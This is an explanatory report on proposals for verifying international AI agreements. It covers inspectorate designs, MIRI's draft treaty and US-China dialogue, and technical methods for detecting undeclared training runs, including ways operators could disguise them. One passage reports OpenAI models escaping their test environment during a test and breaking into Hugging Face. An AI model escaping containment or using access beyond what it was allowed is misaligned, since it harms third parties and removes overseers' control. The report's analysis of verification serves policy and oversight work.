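In June 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, proposed a design that borrows from all three bodies. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members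 used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The team concludes that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate. The figures only partly support this, since over half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

The main layer of their design is a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with figures that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The team wants this automatic trigger because governments seldom accuse a state with a powerful protector. The concern is reasonable, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

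The design works only if a computer can recognise a suspicious pattern, and the team leaves open how to set the triggers. Suppose the network checks 1,000 sites every month, or 12,000 checks a year, and one site hides a forbidden run for three months. If the trigger detects the run in 90% of that site's checks during those months, and gives a false alarm in 1% of all other checks, the agency can expect 2.7 true alarms and about 120 false ones in the year. About one alarm in 45 would be genuine, or one in five if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%.

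An agency could probably manage 120 extra visits, since the IAEA carries out thousands of checks a year. Getting governments to accept them would be harder, because each visit might expose secrets and nearly all would find nothing. The 90% is also likely too high, because a cheat who knew about the triggers could keep the chips equally busy all year, so that a forbidden run caused no visible change. Much of the data would come from the companies and states under suspicion, whereas a foreign seismic station can detect a bomb without help from the country that set it off.

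Automatic triggers would not remove politics either. Governments would have to agree on the settings, and each would prefer settings under which its own data centres rarely set off an alarm. The triggers might work better if an alarm led first to a request for an explanation. Random routine visits would also help, because a visit would then no longer imply an accusation.

### The UN Advisory Body's answer in 2024

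In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose terms of reference included the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, did not recommend one. The members had found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation, and thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement. They instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

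They also questioned the nuclear comparison. The IAEA deals with specific materials and a well-defined set of processes, and states control much of the equipment. AI is a much vaguer category, and companies hold many of its most powerful systems. The members also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. This last point applies more to the use of AI than to very large training runs, which are expensive and hard to hide.

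The group suggested that governments might reconsider creating an agency if they faced the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence. The agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. But the members also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. Waiting for the group's own conditions would carry that risk, since a treaty takes years and at least two of the three conditions would be met only once the danger was close.

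In November 2026 Guterres called for faster action, urging governments to agree within a year on a way of handling AI's dangers that would include every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments could meet that request with a framework that has no inspectors.

### What founding an agency takes

Drafting a treaty is the easiest part, and campaigners have already done some of it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, offers a draft in sections. Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, the same three organs as the OPCW. Negotiators would then have to decide how much a treaty covers. MIRI's draft applies to any cluster at least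 as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A threshold that low leaves less room for hidden computing but would give inspectors many small sites to deal with.

The rule for bringing a treaty into force can matter as much as its contents.

| Body | Talks began | Treaty opened for signature | In force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 18, including three of five named powers |
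| OPCW | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 65 |
| Test-ban body | 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | All of 44 named states |

The test-ban rule gives each of 44 governments a veto. An AI treaty could hardly work without the United States and China, but it would be wise to require ratification by very few other states. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), critics often point to a further advantage the IAEA had: the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response, while governments still disagree about the risks of AI.

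Members must also agree on a budget, much of which would go to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred inspectors would cost $26 million a year at $130,000 each, or $100 million at $500,000 each. Large states could afford the higher total, but the salaries would be far above normal UN pay scales. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because it limits their service to seven years. Wasil and colleagues suggest that engineers may prefer an agency that does constructive research as well as policing.

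Finally, the inspectors need secure laboratories and computer systems. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists certified reference materials, laboratories that analyse environmental samples, and a protected system through which states file their accounts. An AI agency would need trusted machines to examine chips and repeat logged work. Its laboratory would hold secrets from rival developers that intelligence services would want to steal, so it would need considerably better security than AI companies had in 2024. Belfield wrote that year that none yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

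Even a fully equipped agency would depend on others to punish a breach. The IAEA and OPCW refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where politics has limited the response, as in Syria. A similar AI agency would have the fifth of the six powers, inspection, but only part of the sixth.

### Starting before there is an agreement

The bodies used as models also took a long time to become effective. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its board approved the standard agreement for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material in 1971, nearly 14 years after the agency opened, and the Additional Protocol followed 26 years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months just to go from signature to entry into force. At the pace the UN's Scientific Panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow at least 150-fold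 in 51 months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) attributes to Robinson a proposal for an AI agency by 2028. Meeting that date would require much faster progress than the chemical weapons treaty made.

Supporters reply that much of the work can start before there is a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government fund a project to develop ways of verifying AI treaties, perhaps with similar efforts abroad. Scher and Thiergart find that human inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

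An agency might also start small. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* suggests a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies that would build on the institute network. Belfield similarly expected an agency to grow in five phases, from joint testing through shared standards to trial inspections of data centres. The institutes carried out joint tests, but the third phase relied on the AI summits to agree on safeguards, and the summits did not produce the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

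The chemical and nuclear test treaties offer better evidence for preparing early. A preparatory commission set up the OPCW's procedures and trained inspectors while governments were still ratifying the chemical weapons convention, and inspections began within weeks of its entry into force in 1997. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has built most of its sensor network even though the treaty has not taken effect. But until the treaty takes effect, the commission has no right to send inspectors to the site of a suspected test.

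## The view that leading AI states, not world bodies, should decide

Ratification by the United States and China would matter most for an AI treaty. Some people therefore want these two governments to agree first, so that a wider forum later has an agreement it can verify.

The US government also rejects global governance of AI, but it cites different reasons, sovereignty and innovation. A US-Chinese cap on training runs, with inspectors to check it, would mean far more international control than the White House has said it wants.

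### Why Washington and Beijing would go first

A forum without the United States could check at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, however many other countries took part. A forum without China could check more, but its members would be accepting limits that didn't apply to Chinese companies.

Neither the United States nor China can gain much time by pausing alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a deal between the two powers would gain much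 more time than a pause by one.

Two governments can also change their rules faster than 193 can. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a lower cap, two would both accept 81% of the time, but ten would all accept only 35%. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but a majority could not make the United States or China obey.

Chinese officials also give China and the United States a special role. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls them the "two leading AI powers" and says they need to work together on AI's development and governance. But China pursues wider forums alongside bilateral talks. It hosted WAICO's signing ceremony in July 2026, and the next day Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects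 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### MIRI's draft agreement

A November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

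The draft sorts training runs by size, using example thresholds. The table's last column shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the run | A week to two years |
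| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The draft would ban groups of more than sixteen H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could still own an unmonitored cluster. It could secretly carry out a training run that needed approval, but a banned run would take it about two years.

These limits are strict. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which is 38 times the upper threshold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

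Verification would begin with a search for chips. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would look for them using supply-chain records, electricity use, mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Members would then gather the chips at monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections. A technical body would coordinate the work, but the United States and China would also run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on that body's findings about the other.

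Members would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think members could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This part of the plan looks much weaker than the limits on chips, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without large equipment and might not use it in a monitored run for years.

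The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The agreement would be open to as many countries as possible. Members might get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries outside it would face controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a country worked toward superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project.

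In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the plan was technically sufficient, but that governments did not yet have the political will for it. They also warned that new ways of developing AI could make the plan less effective.

### Asking for the ability to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made a much milder request for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not call for a pause. They said that leading companies were close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

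The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names senior signers from competing companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. None of the signers it names works for a Chinese company, so the list is evidence of support from only one side of a possible deal.

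The signers disagree about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Companies could build and test such tools, but an arrangement among American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors, and the signers say they cannot resist competitive pressure on their own.

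Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. The same month, OpenAI models taking one of those tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions to the test. The episode shows why a developer might want more time to improve its controls, but not that governments could agree on how much time to allow.

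The Institute for Progress (IFP) found the request too vague to serve as policy. It suggests that governments first specify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

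Several of IFP's 23 recommendations would prepare the United States to verify an agreement:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes of verification technology.
- The consortium would set up hardware on which government, companies and non-profits could try out methods, and would launch prize competitions.
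- It would also coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would set up research programmes on verification.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help.

The data centre is perhaps the most useful idea for future negotiators, because they could see what inspectors learn there and which secrets leak. Monitoring by intelligence agencies would be useful even if talks failed.

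IFP also wants the US government to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment to gain time and leverage. Tighter controls could strengthen the American negotiating position, but they might also make Chinese officials suspect that a cap was meant to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials would have more reason to help develop verification methods if they expected the rules to limit American companies too.

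### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that the United States wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies and preferred to work with like-minded nations.

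The strongest form of the sovereignty argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not a UN committee. The argument from innovation is that a bad national rule harms one country, and others can learn from the mistake. If every country has the same bad rule, nobody can see what would have happened without it. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

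These are better arguments against a world regulator than against verification. Under the New START treaty, the United States let Russian inspectors into its nuclear bases in return for inspecting Russia's, and no international body gained authority over either country's weapons. A cap on AI training could work the same way. National control also does little about dangers from abroad, since American voters cannot remove a foreign government whose AI systems attack American hospitals. Axios (2025) warned that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

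The speech broke more sharply with earlier policy than the American refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement that February. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at the time of the summit.

American policy toward world bodies changed little in 2026, though Washington's dealings with Beijing changed more. The United States backed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, but Stan reports that in September Kratsios again rejected "a globalist scheme of control" and that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In November President Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that AI's harmful elements needed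 careful management.

### A coalition that starts without China

Another proposal is for leading states to act together, at first without China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI and help defend one another, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that eventually all would.

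Amodei proposes that the United States require qualified outsiders to test models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. If coalition members adopted compatible rules, they would need a common way to measure training compute, and could learn to check one another's figures. But until China joined, these rules would limit what Chinese companies trained only by making chips harder to get.

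The closest existing group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Japan and South Korea were among the early signatories of its declaration, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. China is not a member. The group deals with economic security, does not limit training runs and has no inspectors. Its members could help trace new chips, but Beijing would probably distrust the results because the group also aims to reduce dependence on China.

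### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

China announced in May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, that it would hold talks on AI with the United States. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

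The visit produced the regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said both sides had agreed to it, but the Chinese text published in English referred to AI.

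The two governments announced no limit on training, no exchange of data about chips and no inspections. They did not define "incident" or explain what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

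The channel might help in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick warning through the channel, if they believed it, could explain what had happened and help them stop the model.

The channel could also become part of a verification system. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and they later used them to exchange the notifications required by their arms control treaties. An AI channel could similarly carry notices of very large training runs, if the two countries first agreed to give them. For now, the dialogue can only bring the two sides together, and the channel can carry whatever reports either side chooses to send.

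### What followed in November

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly larger agenda. He expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanges on testing methods could build on the institute network's experience, even though China is not a member. They would not reveal the size of anyone's training runs.

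A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the published account describes no mechanism for AI safety. The main AI result that Bessent reported concerned military decisions. Neither his remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

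Competition over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of its chips, and a verifier will depend more on inspections and China's own declarations. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

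### Who a two-state deal leaves out

Washington and Beijing could not verify a cap by themselves. They would need records from TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands to trace new chips, and access to data centres that their companies own or rent abroad. The United States could order an American company to admit Chinese inspectors to a site in the Gulf, but the host government would decide whether to let the inspectors into the country.

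The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles covered American missiles in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with the host countries to let Soviet inspectors in. An AI deal might need similar agreements with many more governments, some of which are not close allies of either power.

A lower cap would make other countries more important. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take thousands of chips, but reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take only about 116. Many companies and universities outside the United States and China could buy that many. An agreement as strict as MIRI's would therefore need nearly worldwide membership early on, even if only two governments wrote it.

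The most serious objection is about fairness. An AI-designed virus or a system that nobody could control would endanger people everywhere, yet two governments would decide how much risk was acceptable. They might also set the cap just above what their own companies had already reached, and keep everyone else below it.

Supporters reply that a cap could protect people in other countries too, and that those countries could join later. This reply would be more convincing if the conditions for a seat on the governing council were published at the start, and if smaller countries got access to AI services in return for accepting inspections. MIRI's draft allows for both a larger council and shared infrastructure, but the founding members would decide who joins the council.

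Nuclear testing offers a precedent for starting small. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to negotiate a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states eventually joined. France and China did not, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three founders had also wanted to ban underground tests but gave up because they could not agree on inspections.

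## Whether outsiders can verify the use of computing power

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests partly because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. An AI agreement would have a similar problem if nobody could tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Suppose states agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP unless developers report them beforehand. A verifier would then have to look for large runs that nobody reported.

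Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. The rule then covers any run that needs more than

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100's class draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

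| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW |

Each of these runs would use about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 6,500 American homes use in a year. An inspector at the largest site would find about 12,500 servers with eight chips each, thick bundles of cable between them, and enough cooling equipment to remove 100 MW of heat. None of this would show what the chips were calculating, because the same equipment could be used to answer customers' questions.

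*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and colleagues published in July 2025, divides verification into three tasks. A verifier must use more than one check to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden enough chips elsewhere to break the rules.

| Check | What it can show | Whose permission it needs | Condition in late 2026 |
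|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Chip makers and their governments | Works now for new chips |
| Site declarations | Where a state says its chips are | The declaring state | Works now, but needs other evidence |
| Counting on site | Whether the declared chips are there | The host state and the operator | Works now |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Nobody's | Works now for large sites |
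| Power meters at the site | Whether the chips follow the rhythm of training | The operator | Needs development |
| Chip attestation | Where a chip is or what it is running | The chip maker and the operator | Needs development |
| Network limits | Whether groups of chips can train together | The operator | Close to ready |
| Network recording | What data the chips exchanged | The operator | Needs development |
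| Re-running samples | Whether logged work really happened | The operator, who must supply code and data | Needs development |
| Mathematical proof of a whole run | Compliance, without revealing code or data | The operator | Speculative for the largest models |

### Finding the chips

A verifier can start at the factories that make AI chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that these chips need. Factory records show how many chips exist, and a registry could use serial numbers to track each chip between owners. Scher and Thiergart rated a registry as highly feasible within a year, because it needs a database and a legal duty to report but no new technology.

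Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of those, gathered in one place, could complete the forbidden run in a month.

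Once a state has to declare its sites, omitting one is itself a breach. Inspectors can then visit declared sites and count the chips, though this proves only that the chips have not gone elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart rated counting as feasible in under a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site within two. American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile factories in this way.

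Attestation could reduce the number of visits. Servers in several places would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can often show which region a chip is in, though not which building. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-funded government, and thought secure replacements were at least two years away.

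### Looking from outside

Satellites can easily detect a 100 MW data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look more like other commercial buildings. The 10 MW limit comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

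A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether it contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and some other industries use a lot of power around the clock. Satellites are therefore most useful for listing sites to compare with the declarations.

A determined state would also try to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. The upper end of that range is enough for the 29-day run. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a verifier can rely on spotting secret buildings, and recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a hidden site would depend on a stock of old chips, which become less useful every year.

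### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips are doing. Electricity use is promising evidence because all computing requires power, and a meter outside the computers can measure it without relying on the operator's software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For three of the four disguises, a detector prepared only for other disguises caught training at least 99% of the time.

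Measurements from inside the chip are easier to collect but harder to trust. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already produce about themselves. It was 98.2% accurate on ordinary work, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when the operator disguised them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of use in how quickly a chip responds to small tests, which does not require trusting the maker's counters. These signs can show that a chip is busy, but a verifier needs to know much more than that.

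A meter on the cable that supplies the whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on each of 100,000 chips, and it could still detect the rhythm of training. About once a second, in each step of a training run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so a detector tuned to one frequency soon loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting signal through noise.

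With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of the training runs that nobody tried to hide, and it raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings. Of the eight disguises tested, only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

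The disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model, by 93% to 267% in small experiments. If the same were true of a very large run, the 29 days on 100,000 chips would become 56 to 106 days, giving the verifier more time to notice. This is the best evidence so far that a simple instrument could make cheating require much more compute. But Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated power data, not in a working data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would set it off.

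Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem for verification than deliberate disguise. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the better ones. The attempts are inference, so a detector that looks for the pattern of ordinary training could miss much of the compute in such a run, even if the operator was hiding nothing.

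### Accounting for every chip-day

A meter that recognises training does not show how large the run was. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to exclude. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers, the software and the chip's settings. A verifier has to allow for the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used. If the work really used less, the difference is available for something else. As a share of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can be at most about

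β = h(r₁ − r₀) / q

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and q is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The full formula adds a smaller term for uncertainty about cooling and idle power, and the hidden work must also fit in the remaining time. For example, if declared work uses half the capacity and between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden work uses 1.0 unit per operation, then β is 0.2.

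Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the kind the operator declared. In one demonstration, the researchers hid work worth 41% of capacity. When they assumed that the verifier could re-run the declared work at the chips' observed settings, and added other restrictions, β fell to 0.059.

Even 5.9% of the computing power of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would add up to 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days. The 5.9% figure is an upper limit, and someone cheating might achieve much less. But it also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot show.

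A verifier can check an operator's record of how it trained a model by re-running samples of the work. The operator saves the model's weights at intervals and logs the code and data used in between. It also gives the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each entry, so the verifier can detect any later change to the log. The verifier then picks an interval at random, starts from the saved weights, and repeats the work on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next set of saved weights, apart from small rounding differences, the log is probably accurate for that interval.

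A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip site. Over 29 days, that is about seven hours of the site's work. If the operator had faked a tenth of the log and the verifier tested seven separate hours, the verifier would have a 52% chance of finding a faked hour. If it tested about 400 separate minutes instead, it would almost certainly find a faked minute. But the operator would then have to save the model's weights every minute, which slows training, so the two sides would have to agree on an interval between a minute and an hour.

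A verifier can check declared work by re-running it on a cluster that both sides trust, but the operator would have to let its code, data and weights into that cluster, where the staff or the hardware might leak them. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computers this requires "a tall order". Even a perfect log of declared work would not show work that the operator left out, so a verifier needs both the re-runs and some measurement of the total computing power used.

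The more chips a verifier has to cover, the larger the share of their use it must account for. One site with 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If the verifier can account for 68% of them, the rest are too few for the forbidden run. A country with a million chips provides 365 million chip-days a year, and the verifier would need to account for 99.2% of them to rule out the same run. No current method comes close to that precision.

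A cheat cannot easily combine spare hours from hundreds of sites, because chips that train one model have to exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing this limit physically, by having operators divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could deliver text to customers but could not support training a model across groups. A single group would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing any code.

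Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, and it looks like the best option for an agreement that had to start soon. It would restrict permitted uses that need faster connections, such as making video. Better methods of training over slow connections could also weaken it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that separate participants trained over the internet. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token, a model of that size would have to train on about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Internet training is therefore probably still far from breaking this rule, but it would matter sooner under a lower threshold.

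Other designs record traffic instead of limiting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture all data entering or leaving a data centre. A separate trusted cluster would later check whether the declared work explains the recorded traffic. The device would have to cover every link to the outside and add very little delay. It would not capture data passing between chips inside the building, so monitoring that data would require more devices. Some ways of hiding information in ordinary traffic would also remain.

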